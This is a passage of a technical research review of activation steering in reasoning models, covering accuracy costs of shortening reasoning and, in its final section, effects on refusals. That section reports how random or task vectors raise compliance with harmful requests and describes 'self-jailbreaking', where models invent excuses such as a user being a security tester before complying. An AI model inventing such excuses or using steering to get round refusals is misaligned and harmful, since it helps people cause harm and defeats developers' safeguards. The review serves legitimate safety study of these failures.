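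These results look much worse than those of Azizi and colleagues, but the conditions differ. Cai and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode, and the other two models aren't reasoning models, so none of them wrote the long traces that earlier studies compressed. The table also has only one strength for each method. A vector that shortens reasoning by 3% may be too weak, and only a curve of accuracy against length could show whether a stronger one would beat the prompt. The results also don't separate finished outputs from those that reached the 3,072-token limit, which makes Llama's losses harder to explain.

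### Transfer to new problems and new models

RealControlBench also tests whether a vector that improves accuracy on one set of problems helps on others. Cai and colleagues built vectors from 160 MATH-500 problems by comparing correct solutions from GPT-5.1 with the model's own. They chose the layer and strength on another 60 problems, then tested on the remaining 280. They kept the same settings for 40 problems from AMC 2023 and the 30 from AIME 2024, which makes this a fairer test of transfer than retuning the strength for each set.

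The best vector raised MATH-500 accuracy by 2.9 points in Qwen, 3.2 in Llama and 0.7 in Gemma, which amounts to 8, 9 and 2 more problems solved. Picking the best of several methods by their test scores inflates such gains. A prompt asking for better reasoning did slightly better than any vector in Llama, but it lowered accuracy in the other two models.

Gains on MATH-500 did not reliably predict gains elsewhere. All five vectors helped Qwen on MATH-500, but none helped it on AMC. One of them raised Qwen's AIME score from 3 problems to 8. In Llama, the same method raised the AMC score from 10 problems to 14 but lowered the AIME score from 2 to 1. The vectors may partly encode GPT-5.1's writing style, since the steered model's own solutions were not necessarily wrong. A change of style could help on one set of problems and not another.

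Transfer between models is a harder test. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* (Liu and Sreedhar, ICML 2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture. Liu and Sreedhar wrote 470 paired questions about cognitive biases, such as ignoring base rates, in which an intuitive but wrong answer serves as a lure. They took a steering direction from a linear probe on the activations before generation.

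On the three kinds of question where the models were most vulnerable, steering had a gradual effect on the instruction-tuned model. It chose the lure 69% of the time at a strength of −5 and 31% at +5, and every output was coherent. The same procedure failed in the reasoning model at all four layers tested. At layer 31, for example, the rate varied by only 5 percentage points across all strengths and didn't consistently rise or fall as strength increased. The probe could still distinguish the biased questions from the others, so the information was present in the activations.

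This result doesn't show that reasoning models are generally hard to steer, since steering feature 30939 doubled the same R1-Distill model's Countdown score. Liu and Sreedhar used a vector of length one, and activations usually grow in later layers, so a strength of 5 may have been too small. In a further test, their intervention hardly changed the model's predictions on the prompt, which is consistent with this explanation. They claim only that a fixed vector of this size can fail to transfer, and leave open whether a calibrated one would work.

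Another possible cause is that a reasoning model can work through the question in its trace and correct an initial leaning, whereas an instruction-tuned model that answers quickly has little chance to recover from steering. Some vectors, such as those of Sinii and colleagues, still work after further training, but those were learned from reward for correct answers rather than derived from a probe.

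RealControlBench has an even clearer case in which a probe can detect information but steering can't use it to change the output. In Qwen3-8B, probes on 650 of the 1,152 attention heads identified without error, on 40 examples, whether the prompt had asked for a particular closing sentence. Steering 48 of the highest-scoring heads never made the model write that sentence.

### One vector for four tasks

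When a vector passes these tests, researchers often conclude that its direction is the model's representation of the behaviour. This conclusion rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. The hypothesis is usually taken to mean that a larger component along a direction means more of the concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed counterexamples to both claims.

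The first experiment used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers for four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, at four different strengths. Each strength produces only its own task. The second experiment trained two vectors that each steer for one task but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

A small example shows how one direction can do this. Many MLP neurons output zero until their input passes a threshold, and later neurons can add and subtract such outputs. Let x be the amount of v in the activation, and suppose that two behaviours depend on it as follows:

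A = max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

B = max(0, x − 3)

At strength x = 2, A is 1 and B is 0, while at x = 4, A is 0 and B is 1. Doubling the strength therefore replaces the first behaviour with the second instead of producing more of the first. A researcher who tested only one of these strengths would call v the direction for whichever behaviour appeared there.

Length steering may do something similar, even though no one designed it to. If a vector makes a model slightly terser at low strengths but makes it write nothing at high strengths, it is probably not producing more and more of one concept. Testing several strengths helps only if researchers also check what else changes at each one.

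One objection is that Hewitt trained his vectors to behave this way, while a difference of means comes from the model's own activations. Hewitt replies that an average of activations is no more natural, and that trained vectors tend to steer better. He challenges anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely, but accepts that some directions may really be linear. His result shows that successful steering at one strength can't establish what a direction means. It doesn't show that backtracking or length vectors have hidden second meanings, and a vector that nobody trained for four tasks is less likely to have four meanings.

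Successful steering also doesn't show that a vector represents the intended concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found, in two models and five traits, that adding a component at right angles to a steering vector produced practically the same behaviour. If many different vectors have the same effect, that effect can't show which one represents the concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested steering vectors for 950 concepts in a small Gemma model and checked whether the matching sparse autoencoder feature was among the 20 that contributed most to each vector. It was in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. The features may be as much at fault as the vectors, since such features often respond to particular words.

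Shih and colleagues found that effective steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations from correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the length of that difference, the vectors had almost no effect. Copying in the activation from the correct prompt at the steered layer alone also did almost nothing, so the vectors did not work by recreating the state the model normally reaches. They tested one task in each model and chose settings where steering worked well.

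In another experiment, an edit did change the value the model used in its computation. The researchers trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit whose value depended on the order of the moves. They edited the activation that encoded this bit, left the written token alone, and checked the model's next step. In two versions of the task, the next bit followed from the edited value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. When they kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match.

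This test works because the rules of the task determine what should follow if the activation means what the researchers think it means. No rule determines what a model should write when researchers steer it towards doubt or backtracking, so experiments with those vectors can show that the vectors control the model's behavior much more easily than they can show what the vectors mean.

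## What shortening and lengthening reasoning cost in accuracy

Researchers can measure how much a steering vector reduces accuracy without knowing what the vector represents. The studies so far are hard to compare because each used different models, problems and token limits. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested several ways of shortening reasoning on the same questions, including a new steering vector built by editing text.

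### A direction built from edited text

VERS stands for "verbalize, edit, reconstruct, steer". It relies on a natural language autoencoder, which pairs a verbalizer that writes a short explanation of an activation with a reconstructor that produces an activation from the explanation. Vitenko trained both models on layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, a reasoning model with 28 layers.

Vitenko then took one correct trace for a competition problem and found 35 paragraph breaks followed by a word such as "Wait" or "But". The verbalizer explained the activation at each break. The last paragraph of an explanation predicts what the model will write next, and Vitenko replaced it with a fixed text predicting that the solution would simply continue. If e is the original explanation, e′ the edited one and R the reconstructor, each edit gives a difference

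δ = R(e′) − R(e)

Vitenko scaled the 35 differences to length one, averaged them, and scaled the average to length one. The result is a fixed vector N. During generation, software adds it at paragraph breaks in the reasoning trace, from the 256th token onwards:

h′ = h + α‖h‖N

At the standard strength of 1, the added vector has the same norm as the activation. This is a very strong intervention, but it applies to only about 3% to 5% of tokens. The verbalizer and reconstructor don't run during generation.

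A test of single edits suggests that each edit does roughly what its text describes. At breaks just before a "Wait", the unsteered model expressed doubt in the next paragraph 96.5% of the time. Adding the vector from one edit once, at a quarter of the standard strength, lowered this to 74.2%. A random vector of the same length lowered it only to 94.1%.

The explanations may matter less than the method's name implies. The reconstructed activations account for 63% of the variance on web and chat text but only 30% on reasoning traces. In one example, the verbalizer correctly described the model finding a contradiction but quoted a sentence that isn't in the trace. Since every edit inserts the same text, N may mostly be the difference between that text and a typical prediction of doubt. Vitenko did not test whether hand-written texts alone would give a similar vector. Using more traces hardly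 changed the direction (cosines of at least 0.93), but five paraphrases of the inserted text gave vectors with an average cosine of only 0.75.

### Harder problems lose more

On the full GSM8K test, VERS cut tokens by 45.8% and lowered accuracy from 90.3% by 0.82 percentage points. On MATH-500, it cut tokens by 31.3% and lowered accuracy from 91.2% by 3.05 points. Only the GSM8K result stayed within the 2-point loss Vitenko had set in advance as acceptable. Random vectors of the same magnitude, added at the same places, made MATH-500 outputs 5% to 8% longer, so the savings depend on the vectors' direction.

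Most of the MATH-500 loss came from the hardest problems. Accuracy fell by 0.0, 0.8, 1.0, 2.0 and 8.2 points on levels 1 through 5, respectively. Level 5 contains 134 of the 500 problems but accounts for about 72% of the total loss. It also had the smallest token saving, 24.8%. Testing mostly easy problems can therefore hide a method's large accuracy loss on hard ones.

Vitenko also transferred N to larger Qwen3 models. Vitenko ran the small and large models on the same text and fitted a linear map from the small model's activations to the large model's. Vitenko then applied this map to N to get a steering vector for the large model, and tuned its strength separately for each model. On 400 MATH problems, the transferred vectors reduced token use by 30% to 35% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. But the larger models already solved at least 97.8% of these problems, so the results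 are weak evidence about harder reasoning. The next table shows results on 128 competition problems.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy without steering | Change in accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.0% | −7.0 points | 14.1% |
| 8B | 72.7% | −3.2 points | 11.1% |
| 30B | 76.6% | −5.4 points | 11.6% |
| 235B | 83.4% | −5.6 points | 22.5% |

Accuracy fell even in the largest model, where the share of wrong answers rose by a third, from 16.6% to 22.2%. The differences between model sizes are uncertain, and only the 8-billion-parameter model clearly lost less accuracy than the smallest one.

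Accuracy also fell when Vitenko trained the shorter reasoning into the weights. After fine-tuning on the shortest correct traces it had produced under steering, the 8-billion-parameter model, now run without steering, used 33% fewer tokens on 1,000 MATH problems and lost 0.85 points. On AIME and AMC problems it used 16% fewer tokens and lost 4.5 points. Fine-tuning on its shortest unsteered traces barely shortened its reasoning.

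### Steering, early exit, banned words and a prompt

The table below compares methods on Qwen3-1.7B, using the same 400 MATH problems and 128 competition problems. SEAL, used here at its default strength, steers the model from reflection towards execution. The word bans block eight openers such as "Wait" and "But", either at the start of a paragraph or everywhere. DEER is an early-exit method that has the model try a short answer whenever it writes "Wait", and ends the trace if the model's confidence in that answer exceeds 0.95. DEER's token counts include the trial answers.

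| Method | MATH: tokens saved | MATH: accuracy (points) | Competition: tokens saved | Competition: accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERS, full strength | 32.2% | −3.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| VERS, half strength | 29.8% | −1.6 | 11.7% | −5.6 |
| SEAL | 16.4% | −1.1 | 3.7% | −4.3 |
| Word ban, paragraph starts | 24.8% | −2.6 | 12.6% | −6.5 |
| Word ban, everywhere | 30.5% | −5.1 | not tested | not tested |
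| DEER | 37.6% | −2.9 | 7.6% | −2.2 |

Every method had lower accuracy than the unsteered model on both sets, although SEAL's loss on MATH and DEER's on the competition problems could be due to chance. Small differences between methods mean little, because a separate run of full-strength VERS on the same 400 problems lost 2.1 points instead of 3.1.

The best method depends on the difficulty of the problems. On MATH, half-strength VERS lost about 0.5 accuracy points for every 10% of tokens saved, and DEER lost 0.8. On the competition problems, half-strength VERS lost 4.8 points for every 10% saved, and DEER lost 2.9. SEAL lost more than one point there for every 1% of tokens saved.

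SEAL raised accuracy in Chen and colleagues' own tests on other models, probably in part because it helped the models finish their reasoning. Vitenko gave the model up to 32,768 tokens, which leaves fewer unfinished traces for SEAL to fix.

Vitenko also tested a prompt that told the model to solve concisely and avoid repetition, but only on GSM8K and MATH-500. On GSM8K, the prompt saved 34.9% of tokens and lowered accuracy by only 0.09 points. Vitenko's earlier experiments had used 322 GSM8K questions that were harder for the model. On those, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while VERS had no clear effect. On MATH-500, the prompt saved 23.9% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, a loss of 0.7 points for every 10% of tokens saved, compared with 1.0 for full-strength VERS.

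VERS saves more tokens than the prompt, but the prompt lowers accuracy less per token saved and doesn't require access to activations. Half-strength VERS might do better than the prompt, but Vitenko never ran the two on the same test questions.

### Why useful checks disappear too

A shortening method would ideally remove only the checks that change nothing. To identify these, Vitenko forced the model to answer just before and just after 43,539 stretches of doubt in 1,000 traces. Only 1.8% of these stretches turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 1.2% did the reverse. The answer was right both times in 41.4% of cases and wrong both times in 55.6%.

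VERS adds the same direction before all of them. Vitenko built a vector only from doubt that left a right answer unchanged, but its cosine with a vector built from useful doubt was at least 0.98. On 400 hard MATH problems, the first vector saved as many tokens as N and lost about as much accuracy. The averages seem to capture that a check is coming, not whether it will find a mistake. This is unsurprising, since what a check finds depends partly on calculations the model hasn't done yet.

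The activations carry some information about which checks will help. A linear probe scored a paragraph break before a useful check higher than another break 84% of the time. Vitenko used this probe as a gate that switched steering off for four paragraph breaks whenever the score was in the top 10%. On unsteered traces, the gate caught 37% of useful checks. But only about 0.5% of breaks come before a useful check, so fewer than 2 in every 100 breaks that triggered the gate would be followed by one.

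The gate doubled the number of useful checks per trace, from 0.24 to 0.48, compared with switching steering off at random for the same share of breaks. It also raised the number of redundant checks from 2.9 to 7.6 per trace and reduced the token saving from 29.5% to 20.1%. Accuracy was one point lower, which is within the noise.

Given these counts, the lost checks may not explain the lost accuracy. On the same problems, full VERS reduced useful checks from 0.74 per trace to 0.12. If each of them had been essential, accuracy should have fallen by far more than the three or so points VERS lost on similar problems. The model must often have reached the right answer another way. Some of the loss may instead come from the strong push, which could disrupt the argument from one paragraph to the next. Vitenko's tests don't separate these causes.

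The counts also depend on English words, so they can miss doubt expressed in other languages. On competition problems, full-strength VERS made the 1.7-billion-parameter model switch into Chinese in 37% of its outputs. In one example, when English doubt words were banned, the model kept checking in Chinese, writing a sentence that means "But let me check carefully once more", and the detector found no doubt in that output. On the same problem, half-strength VERS kept a check that contained no doubt word in any language.

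VERS removed about 90% of detected doubt paragraphs, but this figure overstates how much less the model checked its work. Any study that measures reflection by English keywords has the same problem, especially if the model was trained on several languages. Researchers could avoid it by using a classifier that covers every language the model writes, then checking a sample by hand.

### Reasoning after an answer appears

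Early exit is based on the assumption that a model gains little by reasoning further once it has an answer. Two studies appear to disagree on whether this is true. According to *The Halt Vector*, stopping R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at the best moment would raise its accuracy on development problems from 66.4% to 82.3%. Further reasoning turned a correct answer wrong on 21.0% of problems and corrected a wrong one on only 5.1%. Vitenko, however, found that stopping Qwen3-1.7B once its answer had settled, and returning that answer, lowered accuracy by 13.7 points.

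The main difference is whether the stopping rule uses the correct answer. The halt-vector study has two ways of measuring when the model had the answer, and both require the correct answer, so identifying the "best moment" presumably does too.

A rule with that information can take advantage of lucky guesses. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random at each of ten points in its trace, and the tenth is its final answer. The final answer is right 25% of the time, but the correct option appears at least once in 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, of traces. Someone who always stopped at a correct guess would conclude that further reasoning had turned a right answer wrong in 69% of the problems, although every answer was a guess. The halt-vector study's stopping point was less accurate than this, since stopping there would have missed the 5.1% of answers that were corrected later, but the same bias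 probably still inflates the 21.0%.

Under Vitenko's rule, software prompts the model for its current answer at each paragraph break and treats the answer as settled when four in a row agree. Reaching that point typically took about 540 tokens. The rule does not use the correct answer. The test used 387 questions, nearly all from GSM8K, selected to include many that the model often got wrong.

| After the answer settles | Accuracy | Further thinking tokens |
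|---|---|---|
| Return the settled answer | 39.5% | 0 |
| End the trace and write an answer | 49.4% | 0 |
| Continue normally | 53.2% | 2,388 |
| Continue with VERS | 53.0% | 588 |

The 13.7-point loss overstates the value of continuing the trace. The loss is only 3.9 points if the model ends its trace and writes an answer in the usual way, probably because it can still work through the problem while doing so. Continuing with VERS cut the later thinking by 75% with almost the same accuracy as continuing normally, though the interval for the difference runs from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 2.7. Some reasoning after the model settles on an answer is useful, but the model seems to need much less of it than it writes.

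The halt-vector researchers' tests of DEER give a better idea of what early exit can achieve without access to the correct answer. They used the same model as for the 21.0% figure, with greedy decoding and one attempt per problem. Each cell in the next table shows accuracy, followed by the reduction in thinking tokens.

| Problems | No early exit | Confidence above 0.90 | Above 0.95 | Above 0.98 |
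|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 87.6% | 77.0%, −62% | 83.6%, −54% | 87.8%, −45% |
| AMC | 77.1% | 59.0%, −53% | 68.7%, −40% | 74.7%, −38% |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 36.7%, −37% | 40.0%, −26% | 43.3%, −24% |
| Selected for early answers | 66.0% | 63.0%, −71% | 71.0%, −64% | 71.0%, −55% |

On the first three sets, DEER lost accuracy in most cases and never came close to a 16-point gain. On MATH-500, the strictest threshold cut thinking by 45% without losing accuracy. The clearest gains were on problems the researchers had selected because the model reaches the correct answer well before it stops. Without early exit, the model failed to end its trace on 34% of those problems, so some of DEER's gain came from breaking loops.

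Other recent estimates of overthinking need the same caution. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) compares accuracy after full thinking with the highest accuracy measured at any earlier point, and finds gaps of 5.6 to 13.4 points across six models. Finding the highest point requires the correct answers, and the maximum of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) also requires the correct answers, because it follows what happens after the first correct answer in a trace. Vitenko notes that this doesn't provide a stopping rule a running model could use.

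Steering has the same timing problem. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), adding a confidence vector after the model had proposed an answer reduced the token count. The position of that answer isn't known in advance during generation, so the researchers also tried steering without this information and delaying it until 5,000 tokens had passed. They suggest that raising confidence too early makes the model overconfident at pivotal steps where it should backtrack.

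### When longer reasoning does harm

Subtracting N lengthens reasoning. Vitenko tried this on 400 development questions, of which the model solved 54.2% without steering. At a strength of 0.25, the number of detected doubt paragraphs rose from 28.7 to 53.2 per trace and outputs grew by 35%, but accuracy changed by −0.6 points (interval −3.5 to +2.3). At 0.5, outputs were 73% longer and accuracy was 1.4 points lower. Neither change in accuracy was distinguishable from noise.

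At full strength, outputs more than tripled in length and 55% reached the token limit. Vitenko reports a loss of 5 points, which would leave accuracy at 49.2%. But Vitenko counts outputs that reach the limit as wrong, so accuracy could be at most 45%, a loss of at least 9 points. Either the grading did not follow this rule, or one of the figures is wrong.

A vector built from the same 35 breaks, but with the explanations edited to predict doubt, was not useful for lengthening reasoning. It made outputs up to 15% longer without detectably adding doubt. It was nearly at right angles to N (cosine 0.02), even though the two edits had opposite meanings.

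Researchers can also use prompts and effort settings to test longer reasoning on hosted models. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which nine reasoning models got worse as they reasoned longer. Accuracy stayed high on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, so they designed tasks with traps. In one task, the model has to say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer is always 2, but irrelevant probabilities or program code surround the question.

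Researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked for more reasoning through the prompt or the model's effort setting. In the natural setup, they sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. With numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% as reasoning grew longer in both setups. With code distractors in the controlled setup, its accuracy fell to about 80%, while that of OpenAI's o3 rose. In the natural setup, DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five numerical distractors fell from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest, but there was no such pattern in the controlled setup.

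The controlled results are better evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because ranking natural responses by length can't separate the harm done by extra reasoning from the mistakes that often make a response long. On the study's logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini became more accurate when asked to reason for longer, yet their naturally longer responses were less accurate. However, in the controlled setup, words such as "think harder" may change how a model approaches a question as well as how long it reasons.

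The harm on the distractor tasks does appear for Claude Opus 4 in the controlled setup. Gema and colleagues found traces in which models considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. A vector that adds doubt could make this worse on easy questions with irrelevant detail, even if it helped on competition problems. Gema and colleagues did not steer activations, so this effect remains untested.

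### Changing the steering as the model reasons

No single amount of reasoning suits every question. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found that most reasoning models spent over 1,300 thinking tokens on simple queries, but that thinking greatly improved their results on complex ones. A fixed steering vector pushes reasoning length in the same direction for both kinds of query.

ReBalance, the method in *Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking* (ICLR 2026), instead adjusts a steering vector while the model runs. It treats widely varying confidence as a sign of overthinking and constant high confidence as a sign of underthinking, or settling on an answer too soon. To compute the vector, the researchers average activations from a small dataset into a prototype for each mode. A control function then sets the vector's strength and sign from the model's current confidence, so the same vector can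 cut redundant reasoning or encourage exploration. In R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the vector acts at layer 19, according to the researchers' page *ReBalance Steering Vectors*.

They report shorter outputs and higher accuracy for four models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, general questions and programming. Vitenko's tests were narrower, covering only mathematics and one family of models. The weak point is the confidence signal. A model's confidence may vary because it keeps rechecking a finished answer, or because the problem is hard and requires comparing approaches. In the second case, cutting the reasoning would remove useful work. High confidence can also mean only that the problem is easy.

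Zhang and colleagues, who choose a vector to match the model's current activation, also adjust its strength to the model's uncertainty. The strength hardly varies, because it equals the uncertainty's percentile and the method acts only above the 80th percentile, which keeps it between 0.8 and 1. Their vectors have length one, so the push is very small if the software adds them as the formula states. Vitenko measured an average activation length of about 900 at layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models Zhang and colleagues tested. A push of about 0.1% of that length would be a surprising cause of a four-point gain, unless they steered a layer with much shorter activations or rescaled the vectors.

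Vitenko's comparison with random skipping would be a good test for ReBalance. Researchers could apply the same steering strengths and signs at shuffled points in the trace. If accuracy and length stayed the same, the benefit would come from the overall mix of steering, not from using confidence to time it.

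## Effects on refusals and on human oversight

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with fraud, weapons and other harms. Steering a model for an unrelated purpose can weaken those refusals. To measure this, researchers give the model harmful requests from a benchmark, with and without steering, and usually have another language model judge the answers. The share of answers judged harmful is called the harmful compliance rate.

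Most of this evidence comes from ordinary chat models and from vectors unrelated to reasoning, so it is only indirect evidence about the effects of controlling reasoning. Two studies examined reasoning models directly. One removed neurons tied to reasoning, and the other analysed what the models wrote before complying.

### Harmless vectors that weaken refusals

Even random steering vectors can make a model comply with harmful requests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added random vectors to instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Falcon families. Without steering, the models complied with none of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Random vectors raised the compliance rate to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request.

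At a strength chosen to preserve general ability, 1,000 random steering vectors produced an average compliance rate of 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, while the model's accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1%. Sparse autoencoder features produced the same average compliance rate. One feature that represents modal verbs, such as "can" and "should", led the model to comply with 35 of the 100 requests.

These interventions were large. In Llama, the vectors were three quarters as long as the average activation, and the researchers added them at nearly every token of the prompt and the answer. Full-strength VERS adds an even longer vector, but at far fewer tokens.

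*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors that a developer might want to use. The vectors steered Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it either to refuse fewer harmless requests or to answer in JSON, a structured data format. On 400 harmful requests, the vector for reducing refusals raised Llama-3's compliance from 2% to 38.5%, while its refusals of harmless requests fell only from 2% to 0%. The rise in compliance is not very surprising, because the vector points away from refusals in general. The JSON vector raised Llama-2's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%, which is more striking because an output format has no obvious connection to safety.

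Steering can make a model more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness in six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points. The effects were much larger when the researchers added simple jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Steering then raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait.

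None of the models in these experiments was a reasoning model. The conference version of *Steering Externalities* adds vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning performance. Its abstract lists them among the vectors that weaken safeguards, without giving separate rates. This makes it plausible that vectors for reasoning length or backtracking also weaken safeguards, but it doesn't show by how much in a model that writes a long reasoning trace before answering.

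### Why refusals are easy to disturb

Xiong and colleagues explain their results by the first few tokens of the answer. A refusal normally opens with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I can't". If k is the number of tokens in that opening, then

p(answer) = p(first k tokens) × p(remaining tokens, given the first k)

If safety training works mainly through the first factor, a vector only has to make the model more likely to open differently, for instance with the bracket of a JSON answer instead of an apology. The model then continues as it began.

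To test this, they ran the steered and unsteered models over 125 harmful answers written by a third model and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. The divergence was largest at the first few tokens and dropped quickly. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. After several sentences of a harmful answer, the text largely determines what comes next, so the two models' predictions would probably converge under many kinds of steering. A better test would be to steer only the first few tokens in one run and only the later ones in another.

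The explanation also needs to change for reasoning models, because their first tokens begin a reasoning trace rather than an answer. A trace can open with "Okay, so" whether or not the model later refuses. The sensitive point may come later, either where the trace turns towards helping or declining, or at the first words after the trace ends.

To look for the cause in the activations, Li, Fastowski and colleagues computed a refusal direction, the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and measured its cosine similarity with each trait vector. In five of the six models, vectors pointing away from the refusal direction raised compliance and vectors pointing along it lowered compliance, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95 under one of the jailbreaks. The smallest model showed no such relationship.

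They then removed the overlap from each steering vector before using it, just as ablation removes a direction from an activation. This typically shrank the average change in compliance by only 15% to 25%, much less than expected if the overlap caused most of the effect. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the removed part. A vector that overlaps with the measured direction may well overlap with the others too, which would explain why the overlap predicts the effect so well but causes only a small part of it.

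Random vectors must work in some other way. Very little of a random vector lies along any given direction, so adding one with 75% of the activation's length shifts the activation along the refusal direction by only about 1% of the activation's length. Korznikov and colleagues also found almost no overlap between the refusal direction and the features that caused harmful answers. They found that early and middle layers were more sensitive to steering than late ones, and think that steering these layers disrupts how the model arrives at a refusal. A reasoning vector is therefore not necessarily safe just because it is at right angles to the refusal direction.

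### Removing neurons tied to reasoning

Reasoning models often comply with harmful requests even without steering. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) measured harmful rates of 33% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 45% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on JailbreakBench. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, both rates were 29%. The researchers propose that training on long reasoning masks a model's safety mechanisms without removing them, because harmful requests now trigger reasoning instead.

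To test this, they pruned (removed) the neurons most closely tied to reasoning. They scored importance by multiplying the size of each weight by the size of its input. They then removed the neurons in the top 40% on a set of reasoning examples, except any that were also in the top 30% on a set of safety examples. Both models became clearly safer. Removing a random 20% of neurons made no difference. The paper shows the rates after pruning only in a chart and describes the result as a full restoration of safe behaviour.

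The random control isn't well matched, because it removes some neurons that matter for safety, while the main procedure spares them. A fairer control would remove random neurons outside the protected set, or neurons tied to some other skill such as translation. The paper also doesn't report how well the pruned models reason. If pruning left a model unable to write a usable answer, the judge might count its output as safe. The researchers chose the pruning percentages by their results on JailbreakBench and drew the safety examples from AdvBench, so neither benchmark is an independent test.

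Li, Si and colleagues also found that adding safety reminders to the prompt made the models safer but worse at mathematics. For the Llama model, three kinds of reminder cut the harmful rate on JailbreakBench from 33% to between 17% and 27%, and lowered GSM8K accuracy from 88% to between 75% and 81%. Their own repair method largely avoids this apparent trade-off between safety and reasoning.

The method, SafeReAct, trains an adapter with two targets. On harmful requests, the model's activations should match those of the pruned model given the same request plus a safety reminder. On reasoning examples, they should not change. The table shows percentages before and after this training. OpenThinker-7B is another open-weight reasoning model.

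| Model | Harmful rate, JailbreakBench | GSM8K accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33 → 0 | 88 → 87 | 81 → 80 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45 → 1 | 92 → 91 | 83 → 81 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 23 → 0 | 94 → 94 | 85 → 84 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43 → 0 | 93 → 91 | 78 → 76 |

Accuracy fell by at most two points, and in a separate check the repaired models refused no more than 4% of harmless requests. A model can therefore refuse reliably and keep nearly all its mathematical ability. The training target includes both a reminder and pruning, so these results don't show how much the pruning contributes.

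If the masking explanation is right, amplifying reasoning components should make a model less likely to refuse, and weakening them should make it more likely to refuse. Random vectors also weakened refusals, though they targeted nothing in particular. Researchers could separate the two effects by measuring how often the model complies with harmful requests at several positive and negative strengths of a length vector and of a matched random vector.

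### Models that argue themselves into compliance

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) studied reasoning models trained on harmless material such as mathematics and code. The models had from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters and included two R1-Distill models and s1.1, a successor to Muennighoff and colleagues' s1. On 313 harmful requests, harmful compliance rates were below 5% before this training and between 60% and 95% after it. The later rates are much higher than those Li, Si and colleagues measured, partly because Yong and Bach set a low threshold for harm, a score of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

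Before complying with a harmful request, some of these models produce an excuse in their reasoning trace that the user never gave, for example that the user may be a security professional testing defences or may be writing a story. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. Using GPT-5 as a judge, they found it in 20% to 60% of the cases in which a model complied, so it explains only part of the problem. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model also stated in its trace that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked to classify the requests as safe or unsafe, three of the reasoning models were right 95% to 99% of the time.

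To test whether the excuses themselves have an effect, Yong and Bach went back to the point just before each one and had the model write a different sentence. They measured how far each version moved the activations along two directions, one for compliance and one for how harmful the request seems. The excuses moved the activations by an average of +3.1 on compliance and −2.9 on harmfulness, compared with −0.2 and +0.1 for the replacement sentences. Both versions followed the same text, so the difference comes from the sentence.

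They then steered s1.1-7B along the perceived-harmfulness direction right after the excuse, using 102 traces they had labelled by hand. Without steering, about 90% of the answers outlined how to carry out the request. Stronger steering made refusals more common. Steering can therefore restore refusals as well as weaken them, even partway through a trace.

These results leave it unclear how shorter reasoning would affect refusals. Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which reasoning models became substantially safer when researchers prevented them from thinking at all, and they attribute this to the models having no chance to invent an excuse. But reasoning also gives a model a chance to object. In one of their examples, the trace contains an objection, "But wait, this is a bit tricky", followed by an excuse that begins with "Maybe". When they steered the model towards perceiving harm, the new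 text began with "Wait" and led to a refusal.

SEAL's keyword rules would label a step beginning with "Wait" as reflection, whatever the model is reconsidering. A vector that suppresses reflection could therefore remove the model's objection to a harmful request, and one that suppresses uncertainty could remove its excuse for complying. Finding out which effect is stronger would require tests on harmful requests, because accuracy on mathematics problems doesn't measure either effect.

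### What people can still learn from the trace

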